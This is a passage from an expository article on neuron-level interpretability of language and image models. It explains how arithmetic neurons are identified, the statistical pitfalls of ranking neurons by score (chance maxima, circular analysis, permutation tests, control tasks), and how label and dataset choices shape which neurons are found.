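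Baeumel and colleagues see this as evidence that models do arithmetic in an organised way, not just through heuristics. But the two descriptions may fit many of the same neurons. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 3 counts as a digit-pattern heuristic in one study and could belong to the units group in the other. Arora and colleagues also found neurons for the units and tens digits of a sum, and note that these neurons match Nikankin and colleagues' results.

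Feucht and colleagues show how such narrow neurons can work together. They identified the directions in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream that carry the answer after layer 18, then kept the neurons in that layer whose output vectors point largely along those directions. Using a threshold they chose by eye, they found the 28 addition neurons mentioned earlier.

The 28 neurons respond to the sum in cycles. One with a period of 5, for instance, responds similarly to sums of 2, 7, 12 and 17. The neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The outputs within each group add up, and the direction of the total indicates where the answer falls in that cycle. For 18 + 4, the group with period 2 indicates an even number, and the group with period 5 indicates a remainder of 2. Groups with longer periods distinguish 22 from other even numbers with that remainder, such as 12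 and 32.

Zeroing these 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

Individually, several of these neurons would look like the remainder detectors that Nikankin and colleagues describe. Their procedure would have trouble recognising others because it tests for a single remainder, and a neuron whose activation rises and falls gradually over a cycle of 20 also responds to neighbouring remainders. This may be why they found no neurons for remainders after division by 16 or more, although a closely related model has neurons with periods of 20 and 50. So whether the neurons look like a loose collection of rules or parts of one calculation depends partly on whether researchers study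 them individually or together.

Shilov and colleagues approached the question without choosing a label first. They recorded the most influential neurons on ten million prompts and grouped neurons that often appeared together. Two of the groups handle numbers:

- An addition group has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19. Removing it changed the model's continuation of "43 active cases (40 at the border and" from "three" to "four".
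- A multiplication group has 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21. It contributes to bare multiplications, divisions, prime factors and the conversion of kilometres to miles.

The usual labels don't match these groups, whose boundaries come from the model's behaviour more than from a school curriculum. "Arithmetic" is too broad for either group, and "multiplication" is too narrow for the one that also handles division and unit conversion.

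The method may exaggerate the separation, because each run of the grouping algorithm assigns a neuron to only one group. It also recorded only five neurons per layer for each prompt, which could help explain why the addition group is much smaller than Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons. The researchers also added a small set of prompts aimed at behaviours already known to depend on few neurons, so human expectations had some influence on the search.

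On this evidence, "arithmetic" doesn't name one group of neurons. It covers many narrow detectors, some of which work in organised groups and some of which serve several operations or formats. A search for the label returns a mixture of them, and the inputs, the unit and the score determine which ones appear:

| Study | Label | Inputs | Unit | Score | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* | Arithmetic | Problems in digits or words | Entry of the MLP output, layer 19 | Activation patching | Half of the top 400 are the same in both notations |
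| Nikankin and colleagues | Each operation | Bare problems with numbers up to 300 | Neuron, late layers | Activation patching | Detectors for ranges, remainders and digits |
| Yu and Ananiadou | Addition and subtraction | One-digit problems | Neuron, late layers | Fall in log-probability score without one attention head | Neurons for a particular answer |
| Naganna and colleagues | Each operation | Symbols, code and word problems | Neuron, late layers | Attribution patching, then activation patching | Shared neurons whose types often differ between formats |
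| Baeumel and colleagues | Each digit position | Three-digit problems without carrying | Neuron, middle and late layers | Fisher score | Large, mostly separate groups for units, tens and hundreds |
| Feucht and colleagues | Addition | Sums, months, weekdays and hours | Neuron, layer 18 | Alignment of output weights with the answer's directions | 28 neurons in groups with different periods |
| Shilov and colleagues | None | Ten million varied prompts | Neuron, layers 0–29 | Frequent joint influence on the output | Separate groups for addition and multiplication |

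## Why every label returns a list of neurons

A search that sorts neurons by score and keeps the top k always returns k neurons, even if the model has none for the label. *Psychological Concept Neurons*, for example, takes the top-ranked units for each personality trait as that trait's neurons, so the same method would also return neurons for a made-up trait.

Suppose a researcher randomly labels 50 of 100 prompts "red" and the other 50 "blue", then searches Llama-2-7B for red neurons. The labels mean nothing, but the neurons at the top of the list will be more active on the red prompts, because the search selects for that difference.

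### The best neuron for a meaningless label

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 in total. Assume for now that their activations are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviation σ. No neuron really distinguishes red from blue, but the measured difference of means still varies by chance, with a standard error of

σ √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2σ

A neuron picked in advance would exceed two standard errors only about 2% of the time. The search, however, picks the largest of N = 352,256 differences. To estimate how large that is, first find the value z that one neuron in N exceeds by chance:

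1 − Φ(z) = 1/N, so z ≈ 4.54

The average maximum is slightly higher:

E[max] ≈ z + 0.577 / (N φ(z)) ≈ 4.54 + 0.12 ≈ 4.7

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The best red neuron therefore differs by about 4.7 standard errors, or 0.9 standard deviations. The odds against a difference that large in a single neuron are more than half a million to one. The hundredth neuron also differs by about 0.7 standard deviations, and the top 1% differ by 0.5 on average.

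Using more prompts shrinks these differences:

| Prompts in each set | Average difference for the best neuron |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 standard deviations |
| 50 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 |

The number of neurons matters much less. BERT has about a tenth as many, and its best neuron would still differ by 4.2 standard errors.

Prompts count as separate observations only if they are independent. If the 50 red prompts come from five templates with ten numbers each, and the neurons respond mostly to the template, the set contains closer to five observations than 50. With five observations, the best neuron would differ by 2.9 standard deviations.

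### Correlated neurons and rare activations

Real neurons are correlated because many respond to the same properties of a text. Correlation gives the search fewer independent chances to find a large difference, but the maximum falls only slowly as those chances decrease. If Llama's neurons behaved like 10,000 independent ones, the largest difference would still be 3.9 standard errors.

Correlation between neurons can also make a false list look more convincing. If the red set happens to contain more long prompts, all the neurons that track prompt length will move up the ranking together. The researcher would find a group of "red neurons" that behave alike, which looks more like a discovery than a random assortment does.

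Activations also don't follow bell curves. Many neurons are close to zero on most prompts and very active on a few. Suppose every neuron outputs the same nonzero value on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest. About six of Llama's neurons would then fire on three red prompts and no blue ones by chance. For those neurons, the difference between red and blue prompts would be 1.9 standard deviations, twice the figure for bell curves. Dividing by the spread measured on the same 100 prompts reduces the difference to 0.35, because the rare activations also increase the measured spread.

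Precision, by contrast, can be perfect by chance. If a neuron fires at random on five of the 100 prompts, there is a 2.8% chance that all five are red. If a tenth of Llama's neurons did this, about 990 of them would have perfect precision for "red".

### Testing a hundred labels

With 350,000 neurons and 100 meaningless labels, there are 35 million pairs of a neuron and a label. In the best pair, the neuron's mean activation would differ between examples with and without the label by about 5.5 standard errors, or 1.1 standard deviations.

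The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. It requires a difference of 5.1 standard errors to keep the chance of any false positive among Llama's neurons at 5%. But if a researcher applies this threshold separately to each of 100 meaningless labels, about five of them should still produce a "significant" neuron. Correcting for the number of labels as well raises the threshold to 5.9 standard errors.

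*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) reports such a test for 72 labels. For each label, it compares how well the selected neurons and five random sets of the same size steer the model towards the label. The selected neurons did significantly better for 43 labels, when about four would be expected by chance. Of these, 42 remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The search returned neurons for all 72 labels, but for the other 30 the test couldn't distinguish them from a random set. Some of those 30 lists may still steer better than chance, since five random sets give only a rough estimate of chance performance.

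### Choosing and measuring on the same prompts

If the researcher now uses the same 100 prompts to show that the red neurons respond more to red prompts, the argument is circular. On new prompts with random colours, the average difference would be zero.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how easily this happens in brain imaging. They used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. First, they used all the scans to select the voxels (small volumes of the brain) that responded differently between conditions. Then they trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. This looks like a fair test, but the test scans had already helped to select the voxels. They repeated the analysis with random numbers in place of the scans:

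| What the classifier predicts | Voxels selected with all the data | Voxels selected with separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object, from real scans | Over 90% | About 75% |
| Which judgement the person made, from real scans | Over 90% | Chance (50%) |
| Either, from random numbers | Over 90% | Chance (50%) |

The circular analysis exaggerated one real effect and invented another.

In a second example, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated an active brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to D. They selected voxels by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests, and then used the same data to compare A with B. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, four times the expected rate. This happened because noise that raised a voxel's response to A also made that voxel more likely to be selected.

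A neuron search can give a biased result if it uses the same examples to select neurons and to test them. For example, a researcher might find neurons by comparing additions with poems, then use the same additions to test whether these neurons respond more to addition than to subtraction. Even if the neurons respond equally to both operations on average, the test will tend to show a stronger response to addition.

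Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that all 57 were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* adds that the error arises when researchers divide neurons into groups after seeing how they respond. If they group neurons by a noisy baseline measurement, those with low baselines will tend to have higher values in the next measurement even if nothing has changed.

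In language models, choosing neurons and measuring their selectivity on the same data can greatly inflate the result. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for the MLP neurons most selective for individual concepts, measuring selectivity with d′, a standardised difference. In a representative model, d′ was about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, d′ on new data was below the level set by meaningless "pseudo-concepts".

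### Controls for chance

Researchers have several ways to check whether a result could have arisen without the model representing the concept. Each tests a different explanation:

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Chooses neurons on some prompts and measures them on others | The neurons fit the noise in the first prompts |
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns labels among the prompts and repeats the search | Any split of these prompts would score as well |
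| Random concepts | Searches for arbitrary groups of texts | Any label would score as well |
| Untrained model | Repeats the search with random weights | The input and the architecture produce the result without any learning |
| Control task | Gives each word a fixed random label and retrains the classifier | The classifier has memorised words |

The direct way to avoid circular analysis is to test neurons on held-out prompts. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) identify this problem and split their questions in two, using one half to choose neurons and the other for statistical tests. They also apply the Bonferroni correction. However, they set the selection threshold by hand for each model, after noticing that high thresholds left too few neurons for removing them to have much effect. Unless they tuned the threshold on the first half only, the test results could still have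 influenced which neurons they chose.

A researcher can also repeat the search on new data and compare the lists. In multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov ranked 768 units for grammatical number in Spanish and again in French. Of the top 100 units in each language, 70 were the same, compared with 13 expected by chance. A random label would not produce such agreement on independent data. But neither held-out prompts nor a repeated search will reveal a flaw that both sets of prompts share, such as an equals sign at the end of every sum.

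### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found statistically significant responses in some voxels because it didn't correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any case in which a method produces an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

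A simple example is a BERT model with random weights. When the model was given 300 film reviews, some of its internal patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, at the uncorrected 5% level. Correcting for multiple tests would remove such weak correlations, but it doesn't explain why a classifier trained on the random model's internal states also did better than guessing.

One paper compares a trained BERT with 100 randomly initialised copies. Every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. These tests used the states of whole layers, so the results for a single neuron might differ.

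Random models do well because information about the words in the input survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a trained model with a random one therefore measures what training has added. A layer that does no better than a random one may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech. The same applies to neurons, since even Wilam's untrained network produced partly repeatable lists.

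### Permutation tests

Shuffling the labels many times shows how high a score can get by chance. If B is the number of shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100, it is 0.0099.

To account for the search, the researcher records the highest score of any neuron in each shuffle and compares the real scores with these maxima. This "max-statistic" correction doesn't require normally distributed data or independent neurons, because the shuffles use the model's real activations. It does require that the labels be interchangeable among the prompts, so if the prompts come from a few templates, the researcher should shuffle whole templates. With five templates in each set, there are only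 252 arrangements.

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, apply this test to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it emergency-department records and looked for units associated with diagnoses. The units are the 192 entries of an internal vector in each of 24 layers, not hidden units of an MLP block. Each unit gets two scores for a diagnosis:

saliency = mutual information between the unit's activation and the diagnosis, scaled from 0 to 1

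selectivity = saliency for this diagnosis / total saliency for all diagnoses

A unit with a saliency of 0.2 for heart failure and a total saliency of 0.5 across all diagnoses has a selectivity of 0.4 for heart failure. Adding diagnoses usually lowers selectivity. A unit that responded equally to everything would have a selectivity of 1/24 with 24 broad categories and 1/354 with 354 detailed diagnoses.

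Each shuffle moves all of a patient's diagnoses together, so heart failure still co-occurs with circulatory disease. After a max-statistic correction and a second correction for using two scores, fewer than 1% of units were significantly salient and selective for any diagnosis. A plain ranking would have returned top units for every diagnosis, whether or not those units were significant.

An earlier study of the same model and hospital data by Knauer and Rodner (2026), *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, illustrates how little a high rank can mean. Its saliency score depends only on a unit's rank for the diagnosis among all 2,304 units, so the top unit gets the maximum score of 7.74 even if the label is random. These are the units it singled out for four prediction tasks, with their ranks worked out from the saliency scores:

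| Prediction task | Diagnosis | Rank | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 5 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 7 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The only unit that ranked first had a p-value of 1. Once the formula corrects for the number of units and diagnoses, a high rank alone can never be significant, so the result depends on selectivity.

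These p-values come from a formula that assumes independent scores, not from shuffling. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that related diagnoses violate this assumption and that the formula ignores how little data some diagnoses have. The two significant results may therefore be less certain than they look. ConceptTracer's top units were for other conditions, including cancer, obesity and depression. However, it also used a new version of TabPFN, a different saliency score and only the more common diagnoses, so the change of test may not explain why the conditions differed.

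### Control tasks

Shuffling labels among prompts doesn't test whether a classifier has memorised words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes giving each word a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. In a part-of-speech task, for example, "run" might always be labelled an adjective. A classifier can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. This measure is unrelated to the selectivity score in ConceptTracer.

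They tested classifiers on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two classifiers have nearly the same accuracy on the real labels, so that accuracy doesn't show that the second can memorise nearly everything. The control can also change which part of a model looks best. The linear classifier was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity there was higher (31.4). In a neuron search, the same control would show whether a classifier trained on the top neurons for "number words" recognises numbers or has only memorised a list of words.

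A result on the real labels can still be true when selectivity is low. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it a single label, so memorisation is the best strategy. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure throughout training, because a word's identity is easier to read from the model than its place in the sentence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that had looked selective in other tests reached 74% on random labels. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the classifier, since the model's own states may also help.

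A control works best when it tests a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains classifiers to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 classifiers tested outperformed the second control.

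Someone who suspects that "arithmetic neurons" detect prompt length could shuffle labels only among prompts of equal length. If every sum is short and every poem is long, this shuffle leaves every label unchanged, which shows that the data can't separate arithmetic from length.

### Real neurons with the wrong label

Ruling out chance does not show that the label describes the neuron correctly. The digit neuron from the earlier comparison of sums with poems would pass tests with held-out prompts and shuffled labels because it does distinguish the two sets, but "arithmetic neuron" would still be the wrong name for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of error a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim.

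Wu, Zhao and Chen found a similar problem with neurons for the size of a number. They gave 17 models prompts from "The number is 1" to "The number is 40". In each model, they used some of the numbers to choose the neuron with the strongest linear correlation and tested it on the rest. Its activation correlated with the held-out numbers at 0.68 to 0.98, far above chance. Because they had ranked neurons by linear correlation, the activations of all the top ones rose or fell steadily as the numbers grew. When they used a rule that also allowed for curves, they found neurons in every model that peak at a middle value, such as one in Llama-3.1-8B that peaks near 18. The linear ranking had passed its held-out test, but it would have supported the false conclusion that models represent size only with neurons that rise or fall steadily.

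Comparing responses to "17" and "seventeen" tests whether the peaked neurons respond to numbers or only to digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the peaked neurons' responses to digits and words had an average correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for random neurons. In Qwen3-14B, the correlation was 0.01, so its peaked neurons may be better called "digit neurons".

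## How the label and the dataset decide which neurons are found

Neuron 7027 of Llama2-7B promotes the tokens "+" and "and". Rai and Yao listed it as an addition neuron because they were looking for seven concepts, which included addition but not conjunction, the grammatical role of "and".

### Seed words and a yes-or-no question

Rai and Yao call the handwritten words for each concept "seed tokens". They kept a highly active neuron if at least two of the seeds were among the 20 tokens it promotes most. Neuron 7027 passed for addition because its top 20 included "+" and "plus". Rai and Yao then asked GPT-4 about 1,300 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a neuron with those 20 tokens was promoting addition.

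The questions to GPT-4 didn't include the seeds, so the list couldn't influence its answers. But each question named only one concept, and the tokens do fit addition, so "yes" was a reasonable answer. With the seeds "and", "&", "plus" and "with", the same procedure would have retrieved the neuron for conjunction, and GPT-4 would probably have answered yes again. Rai and Yao checked the results by hand and had no objections, but a person who asks only whether the tokens fit addition may not think of conjunction either.

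The seven concepts also determine what the whole collection looks like:

| Concept | Some of the seeds | Neurons found |
|---|---|---|
| Logical connectors | "first", "so", "therefore", "then", "next" | 65 |
| Addition | "add", "+", "sum", "plus" | 18 |
| Calculation | "formula", "equation", "algorithm" | 14 |
| Equals | "=", "total", "equivalent" | 6 |
| Multiplication | "multiply", "times", "x" | 5 |
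| Subtraction | "subtract", "-", "minus" | 2 |
| Division | "divide", "/", "%" | 2 |

(The rows add up to 112, although Rai and Yao give the total as 113.)

More than half of these "reasoning neurons" are on the list because Rai and Yao counted logical connectors as part of arithmetic reasoning. Words like "first", "then" and "next" are also common in recipes and stories, so a search for "order of events" would probably return many of the same neurons. The connector neurons may also reflect the layout of the prompts. Rai and Yao put eight worked examples before each problem and edited them into a consistent format, in which almost every step begins with "First", "Then" or "So". In the solution they plotted, the connector neurons were most active at the start of sentences.

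### What the noise test can't separate

To see whether the model needs these neurons, Rai and Yao added random noise to the output vectors of all of them at once. They then measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems written in words:

| Llama2-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16.83% |
| Noise in the reasoning neurons | 4.54% |
| Noise in the same number of random neurons | 11.37% |

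The reasoning neurons matter more than random ones for this task, but the test can't show which of the seven labels picked out the neurons responsible. The 65 connector neurons could have caused the whole drop in performance, even if the 18 addition neurons did nothing. Rai and Yao also didn't test the damaged model on text without maths, such as recipes, where trouble with "then" and "so" would probably make its writing worse too.

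The comparison with random neurons isn't quite fair either. With the noise, the output of the MLP block becomes

y = Σ H_i (V_i + noise)

so each neuron's activation H_i multiplies its noise. On the worked examples, the reasoning neurons had an average activation of 2.51, compared with 1.15 for random neurons. The same noise therefore disturbed the model about twice as much when it was in the reasoning neurons. Random neurons with similar activations would have made a better baseline.

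Rai and Yao repeated the search on Llama3-8B and found 112 neurons for the same seven concepts. But they couldn't repeat the noise test, because adding a little noise to only 10 to 20 random neurons lowered accuracy from 45.23% to less than 2%.

Another of their experiments suggests that the neurons track the appearance of reasoning more than its success. When they replaced the numerical answers in the worked examples with names such as "Dawson", accuracy fell to 7.58%. The reasoning neurons were still active almost as often (1,087 times, compared with 1,119) and just as strongly. Rai and Yao conclude that the activity of these neurons is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning.

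They also acknowledge that their seven predefined concepts may not cover all of arithmetic reasoning, so the search may have missed some neurons. Neuron 7027 shows a different problem, since it fits one of the seven concepts and at least one other that nobody searched for.

### One unit in several corpora

The dataset can change a neuron's apparent meaning even when the researcher has no label in mind. The BERT unit with three apparent meanings, mentioned earlier, is unit 221 in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. It is an entry of the final-layer state at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. The sentences that activated it most differed between the three sources:

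- In questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel".
- In passages from Wikipedia, they described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940.
- In novels, a character took something out of a pocket or case, such as a walkie-talkie.

A search for "songs" on Quora could therefore return unit 221, and so could a search for "historical events" on Wikipedia.

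To find out how common this is, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether they had anything in common. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a single unit. Others contained the sentences that scored highest along a random direction, which mixes all 768 units with random weights. The rest were random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were random. Two people judged each set:

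| Sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Both found none | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns are real, since random sentences rarely had one. But random directions produced them as often as units did, so a clear pattern among the top sentences is no evidence that a unit has a special connection with the concept. Each unit also averaged 2.5 different patterns across the study's four corpora.

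The proposed explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from one cluster. Each corpus covers a different part of BERT's space, so that cluster changes with the corpus. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 in 25.

Some associations between units and tokens held in all four corpora. The researchers took 915 tokens that were common in all four and sorted the sentences into five equal groups by each unit's activation. They then checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of unit-token pairs. It happened for 23–30% of pairs within a single corpus, but in the same direction in all four corpora for only 1.6%. If the corpora had nothing in common, the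 last figure would be below 0.1%, so BERT does have units with a consistent link to a token. But most of the links found in one corpus did not hold in all four, even though a test on held-out sentences from the same corpus would probably have confirmed them.

### Two sets of labelled images

Researchers who study image models often label units automatically, using pictures in which people have marked the objects. NetDissect finds the parts of each picture where a unit is most active, then chooses the label whose marked areas overlap most with those parts, as measured by intersection over union (IoU). In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used NetDissect to label 123 units of a scene-recognition model twice, once with the ADE20k dataset and once with Pascal. Sixty of the units received very different labels from the two datasets.

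| Unit | Best label in ADE20k | IoU | Best label in Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | Autobus | 0.067 | Bus | 0.200 |
| 435 | Runway | 0.071 | Airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | Pool table | 0.069 | Horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.042 | Bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | Pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Unit 239 might be polysemantic and respond to both pool tables and horses. But when Ramaswamy and colleagues checked such units, the label from one dataset usually scored below the method's match threshold of 0.04 in the other. A researcher with only one dataset would therefore have had no hint of the other label.

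The collections also differ in content. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures, so there are far more chances to detect a unit that responds to dogs in Pascal.

Unit 435 illustrates a different problem, which is that runways and airplanes tend to appear together. If every runway in a collection has an airplane on it, a search for either label can return the same unit, and more pictures of the same kind won't help separate the two. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat these labels as similar, and for many purposes they are, but testing whether the model would recognise an empty runway requires separating them.

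A classifier's weights can depend on the collection too. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers to detect 32 labels from the model's internal state, separately for each collection. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of around 0.9, but the two sets of weights for the same label pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. A ranking of units by classifier weight could therefore change a lot depending on the collection, even though both classifiers recognise the same thing, such as ceilings.

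One recommendation is to choose a dataset that resembles the model's training data. This is harder to do for a language model, because its training data may include homework, source code and bank statements, which contain different kinds of arithmetic.

### Labels that are too broad, too narrow or missing

Oikarinen and colleagues give a simple example of a neuron that fires only on pets. They test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat and three wild animals. The neuron's IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat", so the correct label wins. Changing the mix of pictures changes the order of the other three:

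| Pictures | Pet | Dog | Cat | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dogs, 1 cat, 3 wild animals | 1 | **0.67** | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 dog, 2 cats, 3 wild animals | 1 | 0.33 | **0.67** | 0.50 |
| 2 dogs, 1 cat, 1 wild animal | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | **0.75** |

Suppose a neuron responds to pets, but "pet" isn't on the list of labels. A search for the neuron's best label will return "dog", "cat" or "animal", depending on the pictures. A search that starts from the label "dog" can also mislead, because this neuron will get a perfect score if the pictures include dogs and wild animals but no cats.

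Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most wrong labels are either too broad or too narrow. For example, "bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds, and a label that names only one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings is too narrow. The label "addition" may be too narrow for neuron 7027, since it covers only some of the tokens the neuron promotes.

A longer list of labels is less likely to lack the right one. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, object to short, handpicked lists because choosing one means assuming that people's categories also suit the network. They point out that even the 20,000 most common English words may not be detailed enough for a field such as medicine. Their method, concept induction, uses a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia.

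The list of possible labels is still closed in practice, because the program that searches the hierarchy uses only the objects people marked in each picture and links them to Wikipedia categories with exactly the same name. If nobody marked shadows or camera angles, no neuron can get a label for them, however many categories the hierarchy contains.

Labels that occur together are also a problem when the list of labels is long. Ramaswamy and colleagues report the five labels that one method used to best explain the scene "bathroom": toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder than "bathroom" itself for a classifier to learn from the features of a standard image network, so the model probably does not recognise bathrooms by first recognising these objects. A unit that responds to bathrooms as a whole could easily be mistaken for a toilet detector, because most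 pictures of toilets are pictures of bathrooms.

### A neuron for snowy mountains

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied concept induction to a network trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. They labelled each of the 64 neurons in one of its late layers as follows:

1. Collect the pictures on which the neuron reaches at least 80% of its highest activation, and those on which it stays at or below 20%.
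2. Search the Wikipedia hierarchy for the label that best separates the two groups.
3. Download up to 100 new pictures by searching Google Images for the label.
4. Confirm the label if at least 80% of the new pictures used for this check activate the neuron.

Of the 64 neurons, 32 had confirmed labels. Neuron 0, labeled "snowy mountain", fired on 95% of the pictures for its label and 53% of the pictures for other labels.

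| Neuron and label | Fires on its label | Fires on other labels | Median activation, its label | Median activation, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, snowy mountain | 95% | 53% | 5.99 | 0.23 |
| 47, crosswalk | 81% | 23% | 3.20 | 0.00 |
| 28, cars | 98% | 73% | 1.58 | 1.03 |
| 50, field | 84% | 67% | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The rule for confirming a label is based only on recall, so a neuron that fired on every picture would be confirmed for any label. Sen Sarma and colleagues therefore used a separate set of pictures to test whether each neuron was more active on pictures with its own label than on other pictures. The difference was significant for 29 of the 32 neurons, but not for those labelled "cars", "field" and "plant".

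The 53% false-alarm rate makes neuron 0 look worse than it is, because it seems to include any activation above zero. The neuron is usually far more active on snowy mountains, so a higher threshold would remove most of the false alarms. With the threshold at zero, though, the label would be very misleading. If one picture in twenty showed a snowy mountain, only about 9% of the pictures that activated the neuron would show one.

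Five other neurons have the label "snowy mountain", and another has "snow, mountain". Perhaps the network has seven near copies of the same detector, since snowy mountains are one of the ten scenes it learned to recognise. It could also have separate neurons for snow, peaks and open sky, which would be hard to tell apart with this test. Many of the other labels are indoor objects, such as pillows and dish racks, and few pictures of those would contain snow, peaks or sky. Pictures of green mountains and snowy streets would better distinguish these possibilities.

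*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), an earlier study of a similar network, measured how much false alarms depend on the threshold. One "skyscraper" neuron fired on 99% of skyscrapers and 55% of other pictures. At a threshold of 40% of its highest activation, it fired on only 1% of the other pictures. Combining neurons also reduced false alarms. Even with the threshold at zero, four neurons associated with skyscrapers were all active on 81% of skyscrapers and only 13% of other pictures.

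These rates don't always hold for new pictures. With the threshold at 20% of its highest activation, the "buffet" neuron fired on 12% of the other pictures from Google, but on 26% of those from ADE20K. For a pair of "building" neurons at the same threshold, the rate fell from 12% to 5%. An error rate measured on one collection is therefore weak evidence of the rate on another, unless the two contain similar pictures.

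### Testing alternative labels

The most direct way to check a label is to test it against another that fits the same evidence. The two labels have to make different predictions about some inputs. For neuron 7027, a researcher could compare "addition" with "conjunction" by measuring its activation just before the next word:

| Text so far | Likely next token | If the neuron is for addition | If it is for conjunction |
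|---|---|---|---|
| "The total is 6" | "+" | Active | Active |
| "We had fish" | "and" | Inactive | Active |
| "To get the total, we" | "add" | Active | Inactive |

The first row doesn't distinguish between the labels, and a target set made up entirely of sums contains only examples of that kind. If the neuron is active in all three cases, a broader label such as "combining things" would be worth testing. Wilam's contrast set for the Python loop follows the same principle by including the word "for" where it doesn't start a loop.

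Only inputs on which two labels disagree can show which one a neuron detects. Suppose a researcher has 500 prompts, and "arithmetic" and "contains digits" agree on 98% of them. A neuron that detects digits perfectly will be 98% accurate for "arithmetic", and only the ten prompts on which the labels disagree can show that it doesn't detect arithmetic. Adding 100 more prompts of this kind, such as "six plus eight" and "call 555 0142", would be more useful than adding 5,000 ordinary ones.

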